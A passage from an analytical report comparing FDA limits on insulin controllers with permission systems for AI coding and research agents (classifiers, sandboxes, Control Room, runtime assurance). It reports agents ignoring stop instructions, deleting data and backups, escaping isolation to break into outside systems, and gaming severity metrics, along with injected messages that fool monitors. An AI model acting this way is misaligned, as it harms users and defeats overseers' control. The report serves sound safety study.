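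A later controller of the same type can reach the market through 510(k), a less demanding process in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A controller that does not meet the special controls goes back to class III.

### Does direction earn a lighter review?

FDA came closest to giving direction special treatment in 2011, when it drafted separate guidance for insulin systems that could only reduce or stop delivery. Under FDA's *The Content of Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) and Premarket Approval (PMA) Applications* (2011), simple on-off systems such as threshold suspend might skip the hospital pilot study that normally came before a home trial, but predictive suspend systems still needed it. Both kinds can only reduce insulin, so the exemption depended more on the simplicity of the algorithm than on the direction of the dose change.

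The rest of the draft was demanding. FDA placed suspend-only systems in class III and considered them a significant risk in clinical trials. It wanted the main trial to show that low glucose fell by at least 10% and that HbA1c worsened by less than 0.4 percentage points relative to the control group. The HbA1c limit was the main safety measure, used to check whether stopping insulin raised average glucose too much. The second ASPIRE trial later did well by both standards. Device makers and clinical societies called FDA's trial designs overly burdensome, according to The Gray Sheet's *Groups Dislike FDA-Recommended Trial Designs For Low-Glucose Suspend Systems*.

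In December 2011, FDA issued a separate draft guidance for systems that could also add insulin, and in November 2012 it covered all these systems in one final guidance. FDA distinguished three types: threshold-suspend systems, systems that act only when glucose leaves a set range, and systems that constantly steer glucose toward a target. Threshold-suspend systems had their own administrative product code, but all three types were in class III and followed the same general path of studies. Testing would start in a hospital, move to supervised settings such as hotels or diabetes camps, and finish in people's homes. Any company with enough evidence could ask to skip a stage.

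The FDA recommended testing how these systems respond when a sensor reads too high or too low, shows glucose moving in the wrong direction, or stops working. Researchers could do this by feeding false readings into the controller. The test is also useful for a suspend-only pump, because a falsely low reading could make it withhold insulin the patient needs.

The binding rule also treats suspending insulin and adding it alike. FDA's *Product Classification* lists suspend-only controllers under a separate code, but they come under the same regulation, class and 510(k) process as controllers that can also add insulin. Controllers could move into class II without giving up the authority to add insulin.

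FDA cleared Medtronic's predictive suspend algorithm 74 days after the application date (*510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026), while the Omnipod 5 dosing algorithm took 177 days (FDA, 2025). This hints that a suspend-only algorithm may get through review faster, but the applications may have differed in many other ways, and two cases are too few to show that the suspend-only design explains the gap.

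European law also gives no special weight to whether a device increases or reduces treatment. *Closed-loop systems*, an article from the Johner Institute, notes that the EU's Medical Device Regulation mentions these systems by name. Rule 22 of the regulation puts a treatment device in class III, the highest-risk class, if its built-in diagnostic function largely determines how it manages the patient. The rule gives closed-loop systems as an example and makes no exception for those that can only reduce treatment.

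These texts therefore give little support to the case for lighter review, and FDA at first refused SEDASYS even though the machine could not raise the dose. Reviewers do have some discretion, since the insulin rule uses the phrase "as determined by FDA" ten times, including where it calls for appropriate clinical data. A company could argue that its suspend-only controller needs less data, but it would have to show that needless stops do little harm to its intended users.

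## What AI agents now do alone and what waits for a person

An insulin pump can change only the flow of one drug, while an AI agent with access to a computer can edit files, send messages and delete records. Whoever limits the agent has to sort many kinds of action, and it often isn't obvious which ones move toward a safer state.

Coding agents, which write and run software for a user who describes the task in ordinary language, have some of the most detailed published limits. Two examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

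### Where two coding agents draw the line

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex, in its standard setup, works freely inside a restricted area called a sandbox and asks the user before doing anything outside it. The computer's operating system enforces the sandbox, which normally covers the user's project folder and has no network access.

Claude Code has several modes. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, now the usual default, a second AI model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The two standard setups compare as follows:

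| Action | Claude Code (auto mode) | Codex (standard setup) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit files in the project folder | Runs freely | Runs freely |
| Edit files elsewhere | Classifier decides | User must approve |
| Use the network | Classifier decides | User must approve |
| Permanently delete project files that existed before the session | Classifier blocks it | Sandbox allows it |
| Put new software into live use | Classifier blocks it | User must approve, because it needs the network |

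Whether Codex can act alone depends mainly on where the action takes place, but partly on whether it can be undone. Programmers usually keep their work under version control, which stores earlier versions that they can restore. OpenAI recommends letting Codex edit a folder that has version control and only read one that does not. Codex also cannot write to the place where the old versions are stored, so it could ruin the current files but not the saved copies. This does not protect changes that the user has not yet saved to the history.

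Claude Code's classifier takes reversibility and ownership into account more directly. The agent may delete jobs it started earlier in the session, but the classifier blocks it from permanently destroying files that existed before the session. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

A few of the classifier's rules depend on whether an action weakens or strengthens security. It blocks the agent from granting permissions, disabling automatic checks or deleting a test that guards security, but lets it write security code as part of its task. Most of the other rules have no consistent direction. For example, the classifier blocks both publishing a private file, which adds something, and deleting a database, which removes something.

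The user can lift many of these blocks but has to be specific. Telling Claude Code "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) doesn't lift the block unless the user also names the branch, or line of work, to overwrite. The approval normally covers only that action.

Anthropic has also expanded what Claude Code can do without a person's approval. When auto mode was introduced, its classifier blocked changes sent straight to a project's main branch, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The current rules allow these changes unless they break another rule, for example by exposing a password. Insulin pumps gained authority in similar steps, but the FDA reviewed trial data at each stage.

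### How carefully people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, so they seem to read those, though they may reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety.

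Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is much better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%.

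People also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had little at stake because the code wasn't theirs, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its customers can do without prompts. Programmers working on their own systems may well do better than 13.6%. Low stakes do not easily explain the decline, though, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

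The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only six that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. In this experiment, adding a routine human check to the automatic one would therefore have stopped very few additional commands.

This result changes the first section's calculation, where *r* was the probability that a person answers in time. A coding agent's user nearly always answers, so *r* should here be the probability that the answer is right. In that section's example, asking a person was better than stopping automatically only if *r* was above 55%. With *r* at 13.6%, asking causes an average harm of 8.6, compared with 4.5 for stopping.

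Many users skip some approval prompts or switch them off. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff's setups allowed every command that starts with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes.

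Wearers of the 670G insulin pump also tired of its prompts, but those who gave up went back to controlling their insulin by hand. A programmer who gives up on an AI agent's prompts leaves the agent running without a human check.

An earlier Anthropic study, reproduced in the Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how users' habits change with experience. The summary site jc-aiwiki gives the main figures. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble. Part of the change may be that people replaced a default setting they had never liked.

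Watching an agent works well when its mistakes develop slowly or are easy to undo, but badly for a deletion that takes seconds, because interrupting the agent then prevents only its next action.

Anthropic concluded from the study that users give models less freedom than the models can handle. The evidence is mostly about the length of tasks that models can finish, which is a poor guide to how much damage they might do along the way.

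### When a second AI approves

OpenAI has made the same substitution as Anthropic, with an optional feature called Auto-review. A separate AI agent considers each request to leave the sandbox and approves or denies it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
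|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, a person answered three requests instead of the 720 they would have answered under manual approval. A user who sees only three requests is more likely to read them, but the reviewer has already approved any requests it misjudged.

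Both companies have measured how often their reviewers catch dangerous actions:

| Reviewer and test | Caught |
|---|---|
| Codex, artificial attacks that plant hostile instructions in material the agent reads | 99% |
| Codex, artificial cases of an agent doing more than the user wanted | 90% |
| Claude Code, artificial attempts to leak data | 94% |
| Claude Code, 52 real cases of an agent doing more than the user wanted | 83% |

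The tests differ too much to rank the products. The last figure is the most informative because it comes from real cases, but there were only 52 of them, so the classifier's true miss rate for such actions could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In a later test with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

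In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed change, and the classifier would treat that as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. People who instruct an agent in ordinary language rarely state how far their permission extends. This mistake has no close parallel in a SEDASYS procedure, where each press of the button meant one dose of a known size.

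Data from real use also favor the classifier. Anthropic reviewed sessions that its safety systems had flagged and looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode and an AI model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

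Both systems deny an action if the reviewer fails to reach a decision. If Claude Code's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. When nobody is there to ask, the action stays blocked and the agent goes on with the rest of its work. This is a sensible fallback for most coding, where a delay does little harm.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a guarantee. Testers misled it into approving commands. It would also offer little protection against a model that was hiding its aims, because the model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

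### Systems that stop alone and wait for a person

Some security software already follows something close to a one-directional limit. When it detects signs of an attack, it may automatically isolate a computer from the network or lock an account, and leave a person to restore access. Whether isolation is safer depends on the computer. A false alarm on an office laptop leaves the files in place, and the user loses an hour or two of work. Isolating a server that holds a hospital's patient records could do more harm than the suspected attack, and an attacker might even trigger the isolation on purpose.

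OpenAI uses a similar limit on its own research. Its Control Room system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes the steps:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model doing the job. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or pauses the job itself.
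2. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job needs output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not.

The delay can last up to 35 seconds because that software keeps a temporary record of recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. The networked opioid pump described earlier used the same idea. Its permission to run expired unless the supervisor renewed it.

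Giving a model more freedom takes longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, covers three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The move from research to staff use is a large one because it can give a model access to the internet and to the company's internal messages and source code.

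The 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automated system has triggered a stop, and that can take much longer. In September, a research agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Cutting the 35 seconds to zero would have made almost no difference. OpenAI's current rules address the earlier delay by stopping a job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

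OpenAI has also built a monitor for agents that work for long periods. It follows the whole session, looking for signs that the agent is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. According to OpenAI, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. Of these systems, this one is most like an opioid pump that pauses by itself and waits for a nurse. It also has the same weakness, since a user who gets many false alarms may start resuming sessions without checking them.

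Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals fits this approach less closely. A renewal continues a drug that a clinician has already chosen, rather than starting a new drug or raising a dose. This resembles a pump's cap set at the existing dose, not a limit on direction, because the AI acts alone to continue treatment rather than to reduce it. Continuing is not always safer. A patient whose kidneys have failed since the last visit may need less of a drug, while a refusal may harm a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets. The AI needs up-to-date information about the patient to tell these cases apart.

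### Incidents a limit might have prevented

In one widely discussed incident, an AI agent kept deleting messages from a user's inbox after being told to stop. A one-directional limit would have blocked this if it had treated deletion as a move away from the safer state and software outside the agent had enforced it. An instruction typed into the conversation gives much less protection. Anthropic warns that when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, it can lose the message in which the user set a boundary. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Anthropic tells users who want a firm guarantee to write a deny rule, which it says is enforced by Claude Code itself rather than by the model.

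The stop command also has to work without relying on the agent to carry it out, because the agent is the part of the system that has just gone wrong.

Another agent deleted the software company PocketOS's data, along with the backups. Requiring a person to confirm deletions would have blocked this too, provided the agent had no other route to the data. Under a rule that allows reversible actions, a reviewer might reasonably let an agent delete a database that has a backup, but the deletion becomes permanent if the agent then deletes the backup too. Whoever sets the rule therefore has to keep the backup out of the agent's reach, as Codex does with a project's saved versions.

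Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models gained access to real organizations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Requiring a person to approve any contact with an outside organization would cover such cases, if the model could not get around the requirement.

During a cybersecurity test in July, an OpenAI research model got past the controls that were supposed to keep it offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model already had no permission to reach the internet, so a rule limiting it to actions that move toward safer states would have added nothing. The barrier that enforced the existing rule failed. OpenAI has since put several independent barriers around its research models and now tests them by having its strongest models try to break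 out.

Two near misses show how an agent could do harm even while obeying a limit on direction. IT Brief New Zealand reports that an OpenAI model found many stuck programs and issued a command that would have shut down every program it was allowed to stop on that part of the system, but the command timed out before it ran. At Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 groups of running software and had lined up deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress on hundreds of processors, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

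In both cases the agent's commands would have stopped programs that other people might have been relying on. Stopping is usually the safer direction for an insulin or opioid pump, but a pump stops only its own drug. A rule that let agents stop anything without asking would have allowed both commands. Claude Code's narrower rule lets the agent delete a job without asking only if the agent created that job in the same session.

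## Could an agent be allowed to act only toward safety?

A one-directional limit for an AI agent has to cover far more kinds of action than a change of dose. One way to state it is that an agent may take an action alone only if the worst plausible risk afterward is no greater than if it did nothing. People have to define each term before the agent starts work:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Action | Everything a command may change, including what it leaves behind if it fails halfway |
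| Alone | Without a person's confirmation of that particular action |
| Plausible | More probable than a floor that the people responsible have set, such as 1 in 1,000 |
| Risk | The expected harm in one plausible situation, to everyone those people have agreed to count |
| Worst | The highest risk among all the plausible situations |
| Afterward | From the moment the action begins until a stated time, such as 24 hours later |
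| Doing nothing | The agent changes nothing, while people and existing automatic systems carry on as usual |

Let *R*(*a*, *s*) be the risk of taking action *a* when the true situation is *s*, and *R*(0, *s*) the risk of doing nothing. The agent may take *a* alone only if

max *R*(*a*, *s*) ≤ max *R*(0, *s*),

where each maximum covers all the plausible situations.

Suppose someone logs in to an employee's account from another country. Either a thief has the password or the employee is traveling. In invented units of harm:

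| Situation | Do nothing | Revoke the password |
|---|---|---|
| A thief has the password | 100 | 10 |
| The employee is traveling | 0 | 5 |
| Worst case | 100 | 10 |

The agent may revoke the password without asking, because 10 is less than 100. But if the employee is the only engineer who can fix an outage, locking them out might do 150 units of harm, and the agent would have to ask first.

The rule does not depend on how likely each situation is, as long as its probability is above the floor. If it is 99% likely that the employee is traveling, revoking the password causes an average harm of about 5, while doing nothing causes 1. The rule still permits revoking the password, even though the inequality in the first section counts against it. An agent therefore also needs the inequality to decide whether to take an action that the rule permits.

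A floor set too low can make the rule useless. If "the thief erases all the company's data" counts as plausible, doing nothing looks catastrophic and almost any action passes. The agent therefore can't be allowed to set the floor or choose the list of situations. A stricter rule would require the action to be no worse than doing nothing in every plausible situation. This would close the loophole but also forbid an insulin pump from stopping delivery, since a needless stop always does some harm.

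### Where the idea comes from

Engineers have used a similar arrangement, called runtime assurance, for physical machines since the 1990s. An independent, simpler check can override or restrict a complex controller while it runs. The best-known form is the Simplex design, which dates from about 1997, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). In Simplex, the machine normally runs under a complex controller that nobody has fully verified. If the machine nears an unsafe state, a decision module hands control to a simple controller that engineers have certified in advance.

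*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one test for when to switch controllers. The decision module calculates what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more short interval and the simple controller then took over. If the machine could reach an unsafe state at any point, the simple controller takes over immediately. This test guarantees safety only if the decision module and the simple controller both work correctly.

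*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system whose simple controller is a fixed maneuver that rolls the plane and pulls up to avoid the ground. The complex controller in that system can be a human pilot. Engineers have also used Simplex against malware. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the decision module and simple controller on a separate chip, where an infected main controller cannot alter them.

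Simplex suits an aircraft because the laws of motion predict where it will be in a second, and one maneuver is nearly always safer than hitting the ground. It suits a company's servers less well, because no formula gives all the consequences of a command and shutting everything down could be the worst outcome.

AI researchers have approached the problem by trying to measure an agent's side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes penalizing an agent for making otherwise reachable states unreachable. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. The calculation compares all pairs of states, which works in a small simulated world. But twenty on-off settings produce about a million states and a trillion pairs, so nobody could apply the calculation directly to a company's computers.

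That work also describes a problem with using "doing nothing" as the baseline. If a self-driving car does nothing, it runs off the road, so an agent that crashes it is not penalized for damage that would have happened anyway. Following the road is a better baseline for the car, but every task would need its own baseline. The definition above avoids part of this problem by assuming that people and other automatic systems carry on as usual.

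### An agent that runs a company's servers

Suppose an online shop has ten servers and needs six to handle normal traffic. Engineers are installing a new version of the checkout software, and four servers already have it when some payments start to fail. An agent watches the system and can take six kinds of action:

| Action | Who is safer | Can the agent undo it? | Cost of a wrong call |
|---|---|---|---|
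| Pause the release | Customers whose servers still run the old version | Yes, within minutes | New features arrive late, or a security hole stays open |
| Roll back to the old version | Customers whose payments are failing | Usually, unless the new version changed how the shop stores data | The old version may misread or lose recent orders |
| Add capacity | Customers waiting on slow pages | Yes, but the money is gone | A large bill, or an overloaded database |
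| Revoke a password | Owners of the data, if a thief has the password | A new password is easy to issue, but lost work stays lost | Staff locked out, or a program that stops working |
| Delete files | Everyone, if a full disk is about to halt the shop | Only from a backup | Permanent loss of orders or of evidence about a break-in |
| Restore service | Customers who want to buy | The agent can stop it again, but cannot recall leaked data | Wrong charges, or an attacker back inside |

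Pausing the release most resembles stopping an insulin pump. A pause is quick and easy to undo, and the harm from a mistake usually grows slowly. The agent could pause the release on its own for, say, two hours. The exception is when the release fixes a security hole that attackers are already using, because pausing is then the more dangerous choice.

Rolling back software to an earlier version may be less safe than it looks. If the new version has been saving delivery addresses in a new format, the old version may misread them and send parcels to the wrong place. The agent should roll back on its own only if engineers have already confirmed that the old version can read the new data.

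Neither adding nor removing servers is always safer, so an agent allowed to add them needs a limit. Four extra servers for an hour might cost a few dollars, but a faulty agent that keeps adding them could run up a huge bill. Whether revoking a password is safe depends on who uses it. One employee can wait for a new password, but if the payment program uses the same one, revoking it stops every sale.

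The agent should not permanently delete files on its own, though it could move them to spare storage. Restoring service should usually require a person. However, if the agent itself stopped the system for a short time, it could return the system to the last state a person approved, as an insulin pump returns to its programmed rate.

### A working version of the rule

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system of AI agents that repairs cloud services under a rule close to this one. It measures the severity of a failure as

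severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service promises + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the designers choose the weights. A complete outage counts as infinite severity.

A repair works as follows:

1. The agent records the system's state.
2. It carries out a plan of at most 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. It measures severity again.
4. If severity is no higher than before, the change stays. Otherwise a separate agent undoes every command in reverse order.

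In one example from Chen and colleagues, installing a faulty version raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, so the system returns it to 15. In another, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, and the system keeps the change. They call these middle values "hidden" because other agents do not see them, but customers would experience the higher severity. Under the definition of "afterward" above, harm done during a repair also counts.

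STRATUS compares the state after a repair with the state before it, which can give a different answer from comparing it with what would have happened without the repair. Suppose a disk is filling up, and severity is 10 now but will reach 50 in an hour if nothing is done. A repair that holds severity at 20 is much better than doing nothing, but STRATUS would undo the repair because 20 is higher than 10. If the fault would instead clear by itself in ten minutes, STRATUS would keep a repair that left severity at 10, even though doing nothing would have been better.

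Chen and colleagues tested the value of undoing on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try again | 9 of 13 |
| Try again without undoing | 3 of 13 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |

The set of problems is small, but the large gap suggests that undoing failed repairs makes an agent more useful as well as safer. However, the test measured successful repairs, not how often the agent caused harm. On a second set of problems, STRATUS often succeeded by restarting failed programs, which worked because the test's artificial faults disappeared on restart, whereas real faults often return. Most evidence on rolling back agents' actions, like that in *STRATUS*, comes from test systems and published code, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026).

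STRATUS rejects any action it cannot undo or replaces it with one it can, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) puts a similar check in a small trusted program between the repair software and the servers. The program classifies each action as one that can be repeated, reversed or only compensated for, and it limits how often actions may occur. A separate emergency policy covers irreversible actions. The program's safety still depends on another component to work out which services belong together, and the program cannot correct that component's mistakes.

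### What agents can really undo

A rule that relies on undoing actions needs an undo that works. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that groups an agent's actions so that they can be accepted or reversed together. In 15 replayed failures, the system removed every unwanted change, and the task could resume each time. Two simpler ways of restoring files each left 73 unwanted changes, and no task could resume after either one.

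Those results concern changes the software can reach. Companies also sell tools that restore files and databases to an earlier state, but an executive at one of them, Rubrik, warned that bank transfers and actions outside the company are harder to undo (IT Brew's *how reversible is an agentic mistake*, 2026). For example, an agent can delete its own copy of an email but not the recipient's.

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined 38 systems for running agents and 12 research systems. All but one of the 38 offered human approval, and all but one offered a sandbox. None of the 38 offered a general way to make up for an agent's effects on the outside world, such as automatically refunding a mistaken charge. Developers have mostly tried to prevent such mistakes rather than repair them.

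Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that reversibility depends on the action itself, not on who authorizes it. Requiring a manager's approval for a payment may make a mistake less likely, but the money is just as hard to recover.

### Four proposals from 2026

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes Runtime Assurance Contracts. Before an important action, the system runs mandatory checks, and the agent may act only if every check passes. An unknown result counts as a failure. The checks cover whether policy allows the action, whether the information is current and, where the action needs review, whether a qualified person is available in time. If nobody is available in time, the agent waits or stops. An approval lapses if the proposed action or the information behind it changes.

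The main alternative to mandatory checks is to add up warning signs into a score. In one published example, three signs have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the system refuses an action that scores 0.6 or more. No single sign can reach 0.6, so an action with one serious problem goes through. Zabolotnii tested both methods on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent wanted to change a file. The score let through 56 of the 63 changes that the system should have blocked, while the mandatory checks let through none. But the score did exactly as well when the refusal threshold was below the smallest weight, because any one sign was then enough for a refusal.

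The checks did worse in a second test, for which an AI model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing them. They missed 35 of the 79 harmful changes. Some of those 35 were arguably harmless or outside what the checks were meant to cover. Without those, the checks still missed 16 of 62, or 26%. Several misses involved passwords in unfamiliar formats. Requiring a change to pass every check does not stop a harmful one if no check covers the problem.

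*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's authority to the evidence that justified trusting it. If a genuine test result no longer applies, for example because the agent has a new model or the market has become more volatile, the agent's authority shrinks. It can grow back when the evidence applies again, but never above a ceiling that a person has set.

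Shajari tried this with a simulated trading agent. The policy in force allowed orders of up to $10,000, below an overall ceiling of $30,000. When the market entered a condition that the agent's tests had not covered, the limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose practice trades, which a person had to approve. The agent regained its earlier authority when the market returned to normal. The system also rejected an order that it had authorized before the limit fell. Given the same evidence, a more risk-tolerant policy still allowed real trades of up to $5,000. These tests show that the software follows its rules in a simulation, but not that the rules prevent losses. The system also could not have recalled an order that a real broker had already accepted.

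*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes delegation envelopes, which are sets of actions that an organization approves in advance. An action in the envelope must fit the request, rest on acceptable evidence, follow an approved method and be within the agent's authority. More serious actions require more certainty that all four conditions hold. In one example, a travel agent may hold a new flight if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200, but must ask about anything beyond that. The paper reports no tests of these envelopes. One of its sample envelopes is close to a one-directional limit, because it would let a security agent isolate a computer but not delete its data.

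The fourth proposal is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone may submit to the group that develops internet standards. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) describes a system in which an agent loses autonomy as soon as it fails one check and regains it slowly. An agent that had been acting alone might then have to draft each action and wait for confirmation. It regains its autonomy only after its pass rate has stayed high for a set number of rounds.

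The draft is inconsistent about which failures reduce an agent's autonomy. In one place a single failed check is enough, but in another the pass rate must fall below a threshold. If the threshold is 90% and the agent passes 19 of its last 20 checks, the first rule reduces its autonomy and the second does not. The draft reports no tests and is not a standard.

| Proposal | What it limits | What gives the agent more freedom |
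|---|---|---|
| Runtime Assurance Contracts | Each important action | Passing every mandatory check |
| Continuous authorization | The authority the agent holds | Evidence that applies now, up to a fixed ceiling |
| Delegation envelopes | Each action and each sequence of actions | A revision of the envelope |
| Internet-Draft | How much oversight actions need | A long run of passed checks |

None of the four requires an action to reduce risk. An agent could pass every check in Zabolotnii's system and then do something risky that the policy allows. To prevent this, an organization would have to add a check for whether an action raises or lowers risk, or approve only actions that move toward the safer state.

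### Limits on actions and limits on authority

A one-directional limit can apply to an agent's individual actions, such as rolling back the checkout software, or to its authority, meaning everything it may do at a given time. When the limit applies to authority, the system can reduce the agent's permissions automatically, but increasing them requires a person, or at least independent evidence.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) sets out such a limit. The user fixes a ceiling on the agent's authority at the start. Authority may shrink freely below that ceiling but may grow only if the agent meets conditions set in advance. For the online shop, the ceiling might allow pausing releases, restarting programs and adding up to four servers. The agent might begin with permission only to pause releases and earn the rest, but it could not earn permission to delete files,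 however well it performed.

They also suspend the agent's permission if the agent changes too much. An agent that has gained a new tool, new saved instructions or a helper agent may no longer be what the user approved, even if its next action is harmless. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed the ceiling if an outside monitor detects every relevant action and identifies everything that action can do. The second condition is hard to meet because a command with a harmless name may run a script that someone has recently changed.

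*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. A fixed limit on the agents' authority makes this safer, because good performance on easy tasks is weak evidence of good performance on rare, dangerous ones.

Reducing an agent's authority is not always safe. If the agent loses its permissions halfway through a rollback, five servers may be running one version of the software and five another, with neither version able to read all the orders. An agent that loses authority should therefore keep permission to undo what it has started, or another system should undo it.

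An agent can also act unwisely within the limits of its authority. A trading agent limited to $1,000 per order could place a hundred bad orders unless the total is also limited.

### No agreed measure of risk

Whether an action counts as moving toward safety can depend on the weights in the severity formula. Suppose a repair clears six alerts, each with a weight of 1, but breaks one service promise. If a broken promise has a weight of 5, severity falls by 1 and STRATUS keeps the repair. If it has a weight of 10, severity rises by 4 and STRATUS undoes the repair. The formula also leaves out privacy and money.

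The agent could avoid adding unlike harms together by acting alone only if no listed kind of harm gets worse, and asking a person about any trade-off. Medicine partly works this way, since trials of insulin pumps report low and high glucose separately. But many useful actions involve a trade-off. Adding a server makes the shop faster but costs money, so a strict version of the rule would require the agent to ask a person even about that. Small allowances, such as $20 an hour in extra spending, would make the rule usable. People would still have to choose the allowances, but those are easier to agree on than how much money a loss of privacy is worth.

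### Safe steps that add up to harm

If a shop has ten servers and needs six, taking one out of use is harmless, but doing it five times leaves too few. Doses of insulin or morphine can add up in the same way.

STRATUS partly addresses this by requiring each repair to leave severity no higher than it was before, so severity can never end above its starting level, however many repairs the agent makes. This protection covers only what the severity formula measures. If the formula leaves out spare capacity, the agent can use up all the spare servers without raising severity. Allowing even tiny increases would also remove the protection, because seventy steps that each raise severity by 1% would double it.

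Some combinations of actions are harmful because of who carries them out. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a company that lets someone draft payments and approve payments, but not draft and approve the same payment. They add rules about whole sequences of actions to cover such cases, which works for combinations that people have thought of. Several agents may each stay within their own limits while together doing something nobody approved, a problem that Shajari leaves to future work.

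### An attacker who triggers the stop

If an agent isolates any server that shows signs of a break-in, an attacker who can fake those signs can shut down the shop with five fakes. The arithmetic in the first section assumes that false alarms happen by chance, but an attacker can produce them at will, including at the busiest time of year.

In Zagarella's draft, a defense creates this weakness. The draft treats a damaged record as though the agent had failed every check, to stop attackers from faking good results. An attacker who can damage the record can then take away the agent's autonomy. Zagarella does warn that a false failure does more harm when the recovery period is long.

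The best defense is to limit the damage a false alarm can cause. The agent might isolate no more than two servers without a person's approval, which would leave eight running. It could also require evidence of an attack from a second, separate source before isolating anything essential. Both measures would slow the response to a real attack on many servers at once, so the agent must be able to reach a person quickly when it hits its limit.

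### An agent that changes the measurement

Under a formula that counts alerts, an agent gets the same credit for switching off alarms as for fixing faults. The agent might switch off a noisy alarm without intending to deceive anyone, because doing so looks like tidying up.

AI reviewers can be influenced in a different way. Zabolotnii describes a system in which an AI monitor scored each action for danger from 0 to 10 and held any action scoring 3 or more for a person to review. When testers inserted a fake message from the user, the average score of one harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs, the action scored below 3, so it would have gone ahead.

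The remedy is to take the measurement from something the agent cannot change. For the shop, that could be the bank's count of completed payments. Zhang and Zhang apply the same principle to authority. If the agent can produce the evidence for its own promotion, such as by passing tests it wrote, the only firm protection is the ceiling on its authority. But separate measurements are expensive, and some harms, such as a subtle error in customer records, may have no outside measurement.

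### Stops that leave nothing running

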